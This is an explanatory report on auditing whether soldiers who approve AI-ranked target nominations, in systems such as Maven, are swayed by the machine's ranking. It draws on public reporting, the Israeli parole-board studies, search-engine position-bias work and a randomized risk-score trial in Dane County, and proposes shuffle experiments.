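# Auditing Human Approvals for Dependence on Machine Rank

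## Ranked nominations, human approvals and what an audit asks

Armed forces use software, usually called decision-support systems, to find possible targets and present them to the people who must decide on them. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes a decision-support system as a computerized tool that can flag relevant information, forecast events such as enemy troop movements, and recommend actions. Unlike an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks a target without human intervention, a decision-support system leaves the decision to use force to a person. Much of the case for using these systems depends on that person's role. If reviewers approve proposals mainly because the software placed them near the top of a list, human approval is a weaker safeguard than it appears. An organization can audit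 its approvals to find out whether this happens.

### The path of a nomination

A nomination is a case, such as a proposed target, that a machine submits to a human for approval. The machine scores each nomination and sorts the nominations from highest to lowest score. The queue is the sorted list that one reviewer sees in one session. A nomination's rank is the position the machine assigns it in the queue, with 1 at the top. The system may also attach a tier, a labelled band of scores with a fixed boundary, such as "high priority" for scores of 0.70 or above. The reviewer approves or rejects the nominations one by one, and the system records each decision.

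The queue below is invented. It has eight nominations and a tier boundary at 0.70.

| Nomination | Score | Rank | Tier | Seconds evidence file was open | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 1 | High priority | 80 | Approved |
| B | 0.88 | 2 | High priority | 65 | Approved |
| C | 0.81 | 3 | High priority | 30 | Approved |
| D | 0.71 | 4 | High priority | 0 | Approved |
| E | 0.69 | 5 | Standard | 50 | Rejected |
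| F | 0.55 | 6 | Standard | 45 | Approved |
| G | 0.42 | 7 | Standard | 20 | Rejected |
| H | 0.30 | 8 | Standard | 0 | Rejected |

In this session, a nomination's display position, where the reviewer sees it, is the same as its rank. An experimenter could make them differ by showing D in seventh place while keeping its machine rank at 4.

The table has no column for merit, which is how well a nomination meets the approval criteria, regardless of its machine score or rank. The system doesn't measure merit directly, and the score is at best an estimate of it. The table also doesn't reliably show examination, meaning that the reviewer actually inspected the evidence rather than just clicking. The time a file stays open is only a rough sign of examination, because a reviewer can open a file and look elsewhere. D is clearly a default approval, because the reviewer approved it without opening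 the file. The reviewer gave H no more attention than D, but rejected it.

### The question, stated exactly

An auditor wants to know whether this reviewer would have decided differently if the same nomination had been elsewhere in the queue. For D, that means changing only its place while keeping the evidence in the file, the reviewer and the approval criteria fixed. If p(r) is the probability that the reviewer approves D at place r, the rank effect of moving D from fourth to seventh place is p(7) − p(4). For example, if the probability of approval is 0.9 at fourth place and 0.6 at seventh, the rank effect is −0.3, a drop of 30 percentage points.

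An auditor cannot observe both terms of that subtraction for a single decision. The reviewer saw D once, at rank 4, and the log does not record what they would have done at rank 7. Showing D to the same reviewer again next week does not solve the problem, because the reviewer may remember it. An audit can therefore estimate the average effect of rank over many nominations, but it cannot establish that rank determined any particular decision. Comparing approvals at the top and bottom of the queue does not isolate the effect of rank either, because a good ranking puts better nominations higher.

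"Elsewhere" is also ambiguous. The software could move D down the screen but leave its score and "high priority" label in view. It could also change the displayed rank number or remove the label. A reviewer may respond to one of these changes and ignore another. Even the smallest change affects other nominations too, because moving D to seventh place pushes E, F and G up by one.

### Three routes to a rank effect

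Rank could influence approval through the reviewer's attention, beliefs or exposure to blame. These are hypotheses, and military evidence for each would have to come from an audit. A small model shows where each one acts. Let q be the reviewer's belief, between 0 and 1, that a nomination meets the criteria. Let a be the reviewer's loss from a wrong approval, and b the loss from a wrong rejection. A reviewer who minimizes expected loss approves when (1 − q)a < qb, that is, when q > a/(a + b).

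A reviewer may study the first files, then tire or run short of time and only glance at the rest. For the later nominations, q then reflects a general impression and hardly anything in the file. The direction of the resulting rank effect depends on the reviewer's default. A reviewer who approves unexamined nominations will approve too many near the bottom of the list, while one who rejects them will approve too few. An auditor who looks only for approvals that decline with rank could miss the reviewer who approves by default.

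A reviewer may also treat rank as evidence. Even someone who reads every file carefully can reason that the machine ranked a nomination second for a reason, perhaps one that isn't clear from the file, and let that settle a borderline case. A high rank then raises q. Whether it should do so depends on how good the ranking is and whether the reviewer has already counted the same evidence.

The tier label can change a reviewer's decision without changing any belief about the nomination. If the two mistakes are equally bad for the reviewer, the threshold a/(a + b) is 0.5, and a reviewer who gives D a 40 percent chance of meeting the criteria rejects it. Now suppose the reviewer has to justify passing over a "high priority" target to a superior, which makes a wrong rejection three times as bad for the reviewer as a wrong approval. The threshold falls to 0.25, and the same reviewer, with the same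 opinion of D, approves it. Harm to people near a wrongly approved target enters this calculation only as far as it weighs on the reviewer. This route would produce a jump between D and E, whose scores differ by 0.02, while the other two would more naturally produce a gradual change. The routes are not fully separate, because the reviewer can also infer something about the score from the label, which can raise q as well as b.

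### What is public about Maven and its reviewers

The best-documented American system is the Maven Smart System, a software platform that grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon program launched in 2017 to apply AI to drone footage. Its main contractor is Palantir, a data-analysis company. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report in *Beyond Targeting* (2026) that every US combatant command held licenses for it by early 2026. They also describe the result that made the system well known, in which a team of 20 in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003.

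The most useful public account of what the software does is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Computer-vision models pick out possible targets in live satellite or drone video and mark each with a yellow box on the user's screen. Human analysts review and validate the machine's labels. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, compares the available means of striking it by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike from the same interface. An algorithm ranks the strike assets, which are the aircraft or other weapons that could attack a given target, but CSIS describes no ranking of the targets themselves.

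The evidence that Maven ranks targets is weaker. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list functions of military decision-support systems in general. One example, for an officer directing a corps's artillery and missiles, is relaying the "priority for engagement", but that priority may have come from a commander's orders rather than the software's own ranking. Shoker and Dorsey write in *Testing the Limits* that large language models helped to identify and prioritize targets in the 2026 war in Iran, but they do not explain how the prioritizing worked. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* says that Claude, the Anthropic language model inside Maven, ranks targets "by strategic importance", but cites no source.

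Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and the author of a 2026 book on Project Maven, describes a different role for the language models. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she says that they speed up the steps leading to a decision and do not find targets through computer vision. A spokesperson for Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, told her that AI tools help to generate "points of interest". The public record does not document a scored queue of targets in Maven, though none of this rules one out. An auditor would therefore have to begin by looking at what reviewers see. Display position could affect approvals even without machine scores, because a list ordered by detection time also has a top and a bottom.

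Reports from Israel describe something closer to a list that soldiers work through. Dorsey and Bo argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), based on the reported Israeli use of such systems since October 2023, that the software increasingly takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. Shoker and Dorsey repeat reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. If those reports are right, these soldiers had little time to examine any target, whatever its rank.

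Manson again provides the most concrete description of how American reviewers give their approvals. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she describes an Army artillery targeter who was skeptical of the system at first but came round to it. He then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little view of why the machine had flagged them. This is a secondhand account of one soldier's experience. It does not say how many targets he rejected, or whether "accept" confirmed a detection or moved a target closer to a strike. His repeated acceptances could mean that he had stopped checking the targets or that the ones in his queue happened to be good.

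Manson also reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had large language models, and 5,000 a day with them. Strikes ran far below the higher number. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the Iran campaign settled after three weeks at 300 to 500 targets a day, and Shoker and Dorsey's total of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days averages about 340 a day. The 5,000 figure is a capacity, and a processed target may be a duplicate or may wait for a weapon or a later day, so the gap can't be read as the share that humans rejected. Calculating an approval rate requires the number of nominations that reviewers saw and the number they approved, and neither is public. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war.

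### Why an approval does not prove judgment

The military says that commanders decide. In a March 2026 statement quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." Palantir also maintains that people control the designation and approval of targets in every case, according to Infostart's *Már a mesterséges intelligenciát is hadrendbe állítja az amerikai hadsereg* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

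In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson does not dispute that a commander makes the final decision to strike, but she focuses on the steps before it. Maven's developers described to her a decision cycle in which humans took part at six points. Computers were replacing people at three of these points, and at one the human was becoming a supervisor. Her reporting on this dates from 2023 and 2024, so the division of labor may have changed since. She adds that Pentagon policy does not require a human in the loop but calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which she takes to imply something more like supervision.

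Cooper's statement is about who decides, so even if it is true in every instance, it doesn't answer the audit question of what the decision depended on. In the invented queue, the decision column has the same word for A, whose file the reviewer kept open for 80 seconds, and for D, whose file the reviewer never opened. A commander further along who sees only approved nominations could not tell them apart. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission in September 2026, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports her argument that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge a recommendation. Blanchard and Bruun connect the problem to automation bias,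 the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which can reduce the human to a "passive approver".

A reviewer who approves every nomination is also not necessarily relying on the machine's rank, since they may be examining every file and finding that every nomination meets the criteria. A high approval rate or a very short time per decision is a reason to look more closely, but neither measures a rank effect.

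Some of the data needed for an audit may already exist. Manson heard the argument that systems like Maven could improve accountability because they tag every piece of data, so someone can trace it afterward. The Pentagon's AI chief says in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, that Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Records of a detection, its acceptance and the strike order may therefore now be in one place. Manson told Hendrix that the military has not made public how long reviewers take over each decision or how many sources they use to corroborate a target.

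Shoker and Dorsey want independent oversight that can audit the interaction between human and machine as well as the software's technical performance. Published retrospective studies have examined other questions. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven's introduction reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. That finding concerns the results of strikes and cannot show whether a reviewer would have refused the same target if the machine had ranked it lower. If any armed force has audited its targeting approvals by machine rank, the audit does not appear to be public. Evidence on rank effects comes mostly from courts, search engines and other settings where researchers had access to the records.

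## What approval rates by rank can and cannot show

An organization that logs each nomination's rank and the reviewer's decision can start an audit by grouping past nominations by rank, calculating the share of each group that the reviewer approved, and checking whether that share falls toward the bottom of the queue. This check takes very little work, but a reviewer who ignores rank and one who relies on it alone can produce the same approval rates.

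### Two reviewers, one table

Suppose 90 percent of the nominations in the top half of a machine's queues have merit, as do 60 percent of those in the bottom half. Two reviewers each work through 200 nominations. Reviewer A examines every file and judges merit without error. Reviewer B opens no files and approves 90 percent of the top half and 60 percent of the bottom half, choosing haphazardly within each.

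| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals in the top half | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Approvals in the bottom half | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Approvals of nominations without merit | 0 | 33 |
| Rejections of nominations with merit | 0 | 33 |
| Chance of approving a random bottom-half nomination shown at the top | 60% | 90% |

An auditor who tabulates approvals by rank sees only the top two rows. B's errors stay hidden unless someone has measured merit independently of both the machine and the reviewer. The bottom row contains what the auditor wants to know. When a random bottom-half nomination appears at the top, A reads the file and still finds merit 60 percent of the time. B approves it 90 percent of the time because it is at the top. The rank effect is zero for A and 30 percentage points for B.

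A little arithmetic shows what is missing. Let x be the percentage of bottom-half nominations that the reviewer would approve at the top. The gap in the table then splits into two parts:

90 − 60 = (x − 60) + (90 − x)

The first bracket is the rank effect on bottom-half nominations. The second is the difference that would remain if the reviewer saw both groups at the top, so it comes from the nominations themselves. The whole gap comes from merit for A, where x is 60, and from rank for B, where x is 90. The log has no value for x, just as it had none for D in seventh place. A million more decisions would let the auditor estimate the 90 and the 60 much more precisely, but would still not determine x.

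A table without any decline can mislead too. A hypothetical reviewer C judges the top half perfectly, then stops reading and approves 90 percent of the rest by default. C's approval rate is 90 percent in both halves, so rank seems to make no difference. But a random bottom-half nomination would have only a 60 percent chance of approval at the top, where C would have examined it. The rank effect for bottom-half nominations is therefore −30 points, and the difference in merit between the halves cancels it exactly.

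All three cases have the same causal structure. The file of a good nomination contains supporting evidence, such as a vehicle's repeated visits to a weapons depot. The machine uses that evidence to score and rank the nomination, and a careful reviewer approves the nomination because of it. Merit therefore raises both rank and approval, so the two are correlated even if the reviewer never notices the rank. This confounding gets worse as the machine ranks more accurately. If the ranking were random, nominations in both halves would be equally good on average, and the simple table would be a fair test.

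### Adjusting for what the log records

The usual remedy is to compare similar nominations. An auditor could take those with the same target type, imagery age and number of sources, and check whether the higher-ranked ones are still approved more often. Regression does this for many traits at once. It isolates the effect of rank if the recorded traits account for every other reason that higher-ranked nominations might be approved more often.

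Logs seldom record everything that affects both the machine's ranking and the reviewer's decision. Suppose a log describes two trucks identically, but the machine ranked one third and the other fortieth because only the first had stopped at a depot. The reviewer sees the stop in the same footage, and so approves the first truck and rejects the second. Because the log omits the stop, the auditor finds two matching nominations with different ranks and decisions, and wrongly concludes that rank made the difference.

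Information that only the reviewer had, such as an informant's report that the machine never processed, can cause the same bias. If such reports were equally common at every rank among otherwise similar nominations, they would add noise without bias. But informants probably report more often on real targets, and a good machine ranks those targets higher based on other evidence.

Within one queue, an auditor cannot isolate the effect of rank by adjusting for the score, which summarizes the machine's assessment of its evidence. The score determines the rank, so holding the score constant leaves no differences in rank to compare. Across queues, nominations with the same score can have different ranks. A nomination with a score of 0.71 might rank fourth on a quiet day and twelfth on a busy one. But reviewers have less time per file on busy days, so the auditor may mistake the effect of the rush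 for an effect of rank. Search-engine researchers have formally studied whether this kind of variation can be enough to identify the effect of rank.

An auditor can also adjust for too much, for example by controlling for the number of seconds a file stayed open, which rank may influence. If reviewers skim low-ranked files and reject them as a result, comparing only nominations with equal reading times removes the effect the auditor is looking for.

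### The dispute over Israeli parole boards

Courts provide a test of these methods where no machine sorts the cases by merit. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analyzed 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges sat on two parole boards that handled about 40 percent of the country's parole requests, each with a criminologist and a social worker as advisers. About 78 percent of the cases were requests for parole, and the rest mostly concerned changes to its terms or to prison conditions. A judge decided about 23 cases a day, at roughly six minutes each, and two food breaks divided the day into three sessions.

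The share of favorable rulings fell from about 65 percent at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65 percent after the break. The researchers counted a postponed decision as a rejection, since the prisoner stayed in prison either way, and postponements made up 48 percent of all rejections. They suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then make the easier choice to leave things as they are.

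Danziger and colleagues did much of what a careful auditor would do with a log. Their regressions controlled for each judge's general leniency, the severity of the crime, months served, previous imprisonments, the availability of a rehabilitation program, and the prisoner's sex and ethnicity. They also controlled for the share of favorable rulings earlier in the day, in case judges had a daily quota. The first cases in a session still did better, and each of the eight judges was more favorable at the beginning of sessions than at the end. Prisoners in the first three and last three places averaged nearly the same number of previous imprisonments (1.91 and 1.95). Those in the first three had committed slightly more serious crimes, which should have hurt their chances.

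The causal claim also depended on what determined the order of the cases. According to the researchers, the judges heard cases in the order the prisoners' attorneys arrived, and the attorneys waited in a room where they could not observe the proceedings. The judges chose when to take a break but did not know the details of the next case.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, questioned this account. They reexamined the data, added 227 decisions from 12 further hearing days, and interviewed three attorneys, a parole judge and five prison and court staff. They learned that boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without an attorney usually went last within a session. Those prisoners made up about a third of the cases and succeeded 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for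 prisoners with an attorney. Representation was therefore a confounder that the original regressions omitted, but it cannot explain the whole pattern. Even if boards had heard every represented prisoner before any unrepresented one, the average success rate would have fallen only from 35 to 15 percent, much less than it fell in the original data.

Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persisted when they controlled for representation. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, observes that they did not report whether the decline remained as steep. He adds that controlling for a variable such as severity of crime may not remove its full influence if it is measured with error or in rough categories. An auditor who adjusts for "target type" in five categories has the same problem.

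Two of the original researchers later studied the parole boards again with new data. In the discussion paper *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analyzed 804 rulings from 82 days in 2005, 2006 and 2008. The approval rate fell from about 60 percent to around 30 percent within a session, a much weaker decline than in the first study. The decline persisted when they accounted for legal representation in several ways, including separate analyses of prisoners with and without a lawyer. The difference in size may come partly from the choice of cases. Meier and colleagues excluded postponed decisions and kept the last cases of each session, whereas the original graph left out the final 5 percent.

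Officials told Meier and colleagues that the Israel Prison Service had set the order at random. Accounts therefore differ on whether the order depended on when attorneys arrived, on prison and representation, or on chance. The three accounts may describe different years or different boards' habits. Nobody seems to have kept a record that would settle the question, and the causal reading of the decline depends on the answer. An auditor of a targeting queue knows how the order arose, but this doesn't help, because the machine is designed to sort by estimated merit.

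### A decline without any order effect

Glöckner showed that records can contain a steep decline in favorable rulings even if the cases come in random order and the judge is perfectly consistent. He simulated 10,000 cases, of which 36 percent deserved a favorable ruling. As in the parole data, favorable rulings took longer, averaging 7.4 minutes against 5.2. His simulated judge worked in 60-minute sessions and postponed any case that would run over the limit, making it the first case of the next session.

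Long cases, which are more often favorable, are then missing from the end of sessions. With five minutes left, 12 percent of the favorable cases would still fit, compared with 46 percent of the unfavorable ones. About 13 percent of the cases that fit are therefore favorable, compared with 36 percent of all cases. The postponed cases raise the favorable share at the start of the next session. The approval rate started at about 45 percent and fell close to zero, even though order had no influence on any ruling.

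The judge in this simulation needs some idea of how long the next case will take, which the parole judges may not have had. Glöckner also simulated a judge who stops only after a case has run over. This judge's approval rate did not decline until Glöckner discarded the last 5 percent of cases, as the original study had, and let each ruling depend slightly on the one before. It then dropped by about 15 points. He concluded that time management could account for a drop of 15 to 45 points. Time management does not easily explain why the real judges began the day at 65 percent. Meier and colleagues also tested several of his predictions on the new data and found little sign that session length was the main cause.

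The size of the original effect was itself a reason for doubt. Glöckner calculates that a fall from 65 to 5 percent is about twice the conventional threshold for a large effect in psychology, while an experiment on mental depletion across 23 laboratories found an effect close to zero. It is still plausible that order had some influence on the parole rulings, but how much of the decline it explains can't be determined from the records.

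Targeting logs could contain the same artifact. If approving a nomination takes longer than rejecting it, perhaps because the reviewer has to write a justification, then reviewers get far down the queue mostly in sessions with many rejections. Approval rates at low ranks will then look low even if rank has no effect. An auditor can reduce this bias by comparing only queue positions that reviewers reached in every session, and by marking nominations carried over from an earlier session. This requires a log that includes the nominations nobody reached. Glöckner built his simulation from published averages, without access to the rulings, so an outside auditor could run a similar check on a classified log with only a few summary figures.

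### Other things that change down the list

Fatigue is awkward to classify because it is partly what an audit is meant to detect. A reviewer is more tired at the fortieth nomination than at the fourth, so fatigue is part of the effect of display position. But the reviewer would tire just as much over an unsorted list. A decline in approvals caused by fatigue is a reason for shorter sessions, but it does not show that the reviewer trusts the machine's ranking.

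The effects of fatigue are also hard to separate from those of time. In the parole data, a case's place in the session and the minutes elapsed had a correlation of 0.72. When Danziger and colleagues put both in one regression, only place was statistically significant, and they cautiously suggested that deciding tires judges more than waiting does. The time of day may matter too. Meier and colleagues cite research in which students did worse on tests later in the day. If every shift starts its queue at six in the morning, rank and hour rise together, and their effects cannot be separated using the log. Starting queues at different hours would help to distinguish them.

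Meier and colleagues also cite work on asylum judges, who were less likely to grant earlier applications, the opposite of the parole pattern, so an auditor cannot subtract a standard allowance for such effects.

New intelligence can arrive while the reviewer works. The machine may score a truck at eight o'clock, and a drone may film children climbing out of it before the reviewer reaches it at eleven and rightly rejects it. Low-ranked nominations wait longer, so there is more time for new evidence about them to arrive. If the log stores only the evidence from the time of scoring, these rejections will look like an effect of rank. If the software re-sorts the queue whenever information comes in, the stored rank may differ from the one the reviewer saw.

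The assignment of work can also make approval rates decline with rank in the combined log when no individual reviewer's rate does. Suppose junior reviewers get queues of 10 nominations and approve 80 percent at every rank. Senior reviewers get the same number of queues, each with 20 harder nominations, and approve 40 percent at every rank. In the combined log, the approval rate is 60 percent for ranks 1 to 10 and 40 percent for ranks 11 to 20, because only senior reviewers see the lower ranks. Separate tables for each reviewer remove this problem but not confounding by merit, which operates within every queue.

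### What the records can still reveal

Auditors can still use descriptive records to find some problems without knowing the rank effect. Decision times are the clearest example. If a reviewer approves a nomination two seconds after opening a ten-page file, they did not read it on screen in that session. They may have read it earlier or heard a briefing, and an auditor can ask whether they did.

Review times are easier to interpret when the auditor separates approvals from rejections. Danziger and colleagues found that unfavorable rulings had shorter hearings and shorter written verdicts, and took this as a sign that rejection was the easier choice. In a targeting log, approvals that take much less time than rejections would suggest that approval is the default, but they could also mean that the good nominations were obvious. If reading times get shorter further down the queue while the approval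 rate holds steady, the auditor would have reason to look for reviewers like C.

Near-uniform approval may mean that someone else has already made the decision. The parole judges approved every case in which the prosecution and defense had already reached an agreement. Danziger and colleagues left these cases out because the judges were not really deciding anything. A targeting reviewer who approves 99 percent of nominations may likewise be confirming work that analysts finished earlier. The auditor then has to establish that the analysts examined the files and were not counting on the reviewer to do it. Near-uniform approval also limits how much a high rank can raise the approval rate. If a reviewer approves 99 percent of the bottom half, moving those nominations to the top can raise their approval rate by at most one percentage point.

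Predictability is a related sign. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* proposes it as a measure of judges' indifference, using about half a million US asylum decisions. If someone can predict a ruling before the judge hears the case, the facts that come out at the hearing may carry little weight. An auditor could try to predict approvals from rank and score alone. A high success rate would justify a closer look, but it would not distinguish A from B, because guessing "approved" every time is right for 75 percent of either's decisions.

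Differences between reviewers allow a somewhat stronger inference. If the organization assigns queues by rotation, each reviewer should get nominations of about the same merit at each rank over time. Suppose one reviewer's approval rate falls from 90 percent in the top half to 60 percent in the bottom half, while a colleague's stays near 90 percent throughout. If there are enough decisions to rule out luck, the two must be treating low-ranked nominations differently, because merit cannot explain the contrast. The log does not show which of them is at fault. The first could be as careful as A or as careless as B, and the second could be lenient or have stopped reading halfway down.

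Asking reviewers is unlikely to resolve whether rank influenced their approvals. When Danziger and colleagues surveyed 16 parole board members, 15 said the order of cases had no relation to the rulings, and none picked the pattern in the data.

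## Experiments that change the order at random

An experimenter can't tell from the log how often a reviewer would approve low-ranked nominations at the top of the queue, but can put some there and count the approvals. If the order is random, a nomination's position doesn't depend on its score, its evidence or anything else about it, so merit can't explain a consistent difference in approval between the top and the bottom.

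Shuffling the queue would distinguish the three hypothetical reviewers from the previous section: A, who reads every file; B, who goes by position; and C, who stops reading halfway down. If the software shuffles the whole queue and hides the machine's ranks, 75 percent of the nominations in each half have merit on average, because the shuffle mixes the group in which 90 percent have merit with the group in which 60 percent do.

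| Approval rate | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine order, top half | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Machine order, bottom half | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Shuffled order, top half | 75% | 90% | 75% |
| Shuffled order, bottom half | 75% | 60% | 90% |

After the shuffle, A's gap disappears and B's stays at 30 points. C's approval rate is now 15 points lower in the top half, where C reads the files.

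Let p_i(k) be the chance that the reviewer approves nomination i at display position k. In an ordinary log, the approval rate at position k covers only the nominations that the machine ranked there. In shuffled queues, it covers a random sample of all nominations, so the difference between the rates at positions j and k estimates the average of p_i(j) − p_i(k). The auditor doesn't have to measure merit. However, merit evens out across positions only over many queues, because the best nominations in any one shuffled queue may land at the top by luck.

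### How much of the queue to shuffle

An experimenter can randomize less than the whole queue. The table compares five designs for a queue of eight nominations, four in each of two tiers.

| Design | What it estimates | How far it disturbs the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Full shuffle | Approval at every position, averaged over all nominations | The top nomination falls 3.5 places on average, and comes last in one queue out of eight |
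| Shuffle of the top four | Effect of positions 1 to 4 on the four highest-ranked nominations | The top nomination falls 1.5 places on average, and ranks 5 to 8 stay where they are |
| Swap of positions 2 and 7 in half the queues | Effect of moving between those positions, for the nominations ranked there | Two nominations move five places in half the queues |
| Swap of neighbors in half the queues | Effect of a single step, for that pair | Two nominations move one place in half the queues |
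| Shuffle within each tier | Effect of position among nominations with the same label | No nomination moves more than three places or leaves its tier |

Swapping two distant positions shows which nominations are most affected by position. Suppose reviewers approve the machine's second-ranked nominations 95 percent of the time in second position and 93 percent in seventh, and its seventh-ranked nominations 55 percent of the time in second position and 35 percent in seventh. Approval averages 11 percentage points higher in second position, but nearly all of that difference comes from the seventh-ranked nominations. A full shuffle allows the same breakdown, but with fewer observations of each combination of machine rank and displayed position.

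Shuffling within tiers suits software that displays a label, because a full shuffle would put "standard" nominations above "high priority" ones, which would look like a fault to a reviewer who hadn't been warned. However, this design can't measure the effect of the label, because every nomination always appears with its own label.

Neighbor swaps disturb the queue least, but they measure small effects. If approval falls by 30 points between first and eighth position, the average step is only about 4 points, so detecting one step takes many more decisions than detecting the whole drop. An auditor also cannot simply add up the steps, because each comes from a different pair of nominations.

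*Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search* (Wang, Golbandi and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways of randomizing results on two Google services that search a user's own email and stored files. RandTopN shuffled the top three results in email search and the top five in file search. RandPair, which disturbs the order less, swapped the results at positions k − 1 and k at random, with a separate experiment for each pair. An earlier search experiment had swapped the first result with the one at position k.

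Both estimates assume that the chance of a click at position k is the chance that the user examines that position, written θ_k, multiplied by the chance that the result is relevant. Shuffling makes average relevance equal at every position, so the number of clicks at k is proportional to θ_k. A neighbor swap gives only the ratio of θ_k to θ_(k−1), but multiplying these ratios compares positions that are farther apart. If position 2 gets 80 percent of the clicks of position 1, and position 3 gets 75 percent of the clicks of position 2, users examine position 3 about 60 percent as often as position 1.

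The two methods gave closely matching estimates on both services, but RandTopN reduced search quality much more than swapping pairs of results did. Wang and colleagues measured quality by averaging one divided by the position of the clicked result, so a click on the first result counts 1 and a click on the second counts ½. RandTopN lowered this measure by 13.9 percent in email search and 31.0 percent in file search. Swapping the first two results lowered it by 6.8 and 12.4 percent. Swaps further down made no statistically detectable difference, although fewer clicks there also made the measurements noisier. Because shuffling reduced search quality, Wang and colleagues looked for a regression method that doesn't require it.

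Multiplying the effects of each step in rank to get a total is less safe for approvals than for clicks. The model behind the multiplication assumes that nobody clicks a result they haven't examined, but a reviewer can approve a nomination by default. An auditor who swaps neighbors can still report the effect of each step separately.

### Display position and displayed rank

When the software moves nomination D to seventh place but leaves "rank 4" beside its name, the reviewer sees two conflicting cues, the position and the rank number. A two-by-two experiment can separate their effects by randomly assigning each queue to machine order or shuffled order, and independently to a version that shows or hides the rank number. The version that hides the number must also hide the score and the tier label, since a score of 0.94 would reveal the rank. The software also shows reviewers whether a queue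 is in machine order.

The approval rates below are invented and cover only nominations that the machine ranked first or second out of eight. Because a random draw assigned the queues, these nominations are on average equally good in all four versions.

| | Rank shown | Rank hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Machine order | 90% | 86% |
| Shuffled order | 84% | 70% |

In the bottom-right cell, reviewers know that position means nothing and can't see the machine's rank. They approve 70 percent of items. Displaying the rank in shuffled queues raises approval by 14 points, to 84 percent.

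When the rank is hidden, restoring the machine's order raises approval by 16 points, from 70 to 86 percent. This increase has two possible sources. Reviewers may pay more attention to nominations near the top, and they may also infer a high rank from a high position because they know the list is sorted. The left column helps to separate these effects. When the rank is visible, reviewers learn nothing more about it from the position, and restoring the order adds only 6 points, which is closer to the effect of position alone.

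Together the two cues add 20 points, less than the 30-point sum of their separate effects (14 and 16), because they convey much of the same information. An auditor who only shuffled the order would therefore have found an effect of 6 points if the rank stayed on the screen, or 16 if it was hidden. If the software in daily use displays the rank, the 6-point figure is the effect of changing the order there, but it leaves out most of the machine's influence.

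### Withholding the recommendation

An experiment in a Dane County, Wisconsin, court went further by sometimes giving the judge no machine assessment at all. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first randomized trial of how a modern risk score affects judges. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, rates from 1 to 6 the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date and, separately, the risk that they will commit a new crime before trial. It also flags the risk of a violent crime. A formula turns these ratings into a recommendation to require cash bail or to accept a signature bond, which is a promise to return.

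Court employees calculated the score for every case, but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, and nobody else knew them in advance, so prosecutors could not choose a case's group. The judge always had the police officer's affidavit and sometimes heard about the person's job, family or criminal history from the lawyers. The court assigned cases this way for about 30 months from mid-2017. The published analyses use 1,891 first arrests from the first 12 months.

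*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) compared each of the judge's decisions with the machine's recommendation for that case, including the recommendations the judge never saw. The judge agreed with the machine about 5.6 percentage points more often when the recommendation was available. The standard error was 2.0 points, so the data are consistent with an increase of roughly 2 to 10 points. The judge accepted a signature bond in 705 of 943 cases without the score (about 75 percent) and in 705 of 948 cases with it (about 74 percent). The score evidently moved some decisions toward bail and others away from it, which left the overall rate almost unchanged.

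The extra agreement did not make the decisions detectably more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted an error when the judge required cash bail from someone who would not have committed a new crime without it, or accepted a signature bond from someone who then committed one. The error rate was about the same in both groups. These are interim data from one county, which they present to illustrate their method before the trial's final results.

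An armed force could run the equivalent by hiding ranks, scores and labels in half its queues and presenting those nominations in random order. The software would still have to calculate and record the hidden ranks so that the auditor could measure agreement. An overall approval rate would have missed the score's influence in Dane County, and it could miss the machine's influence in a targeting cell if reviewers approve more of the high-ranked nominations and fewer of the low-ranked ones. This design estimates the combined effect of everything the machine displays, so it cannot separate the effects of position, number and label. The Dane County judge also decided one case at a time, with no ranked list, so the 5.6 points do not estimate a rank effect.

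### Where random order has changed decisions

A 1975 California law introduced a lottery for ballot order after the state's supreme court struck down ballots that listed incumbents first. Officials draw the letters of the alphabet from a container, and the resulting alphabet sets the order of candidates for statewide office. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) uses this lottery to study 473 candidates in 80 races between 1978 and 2002.

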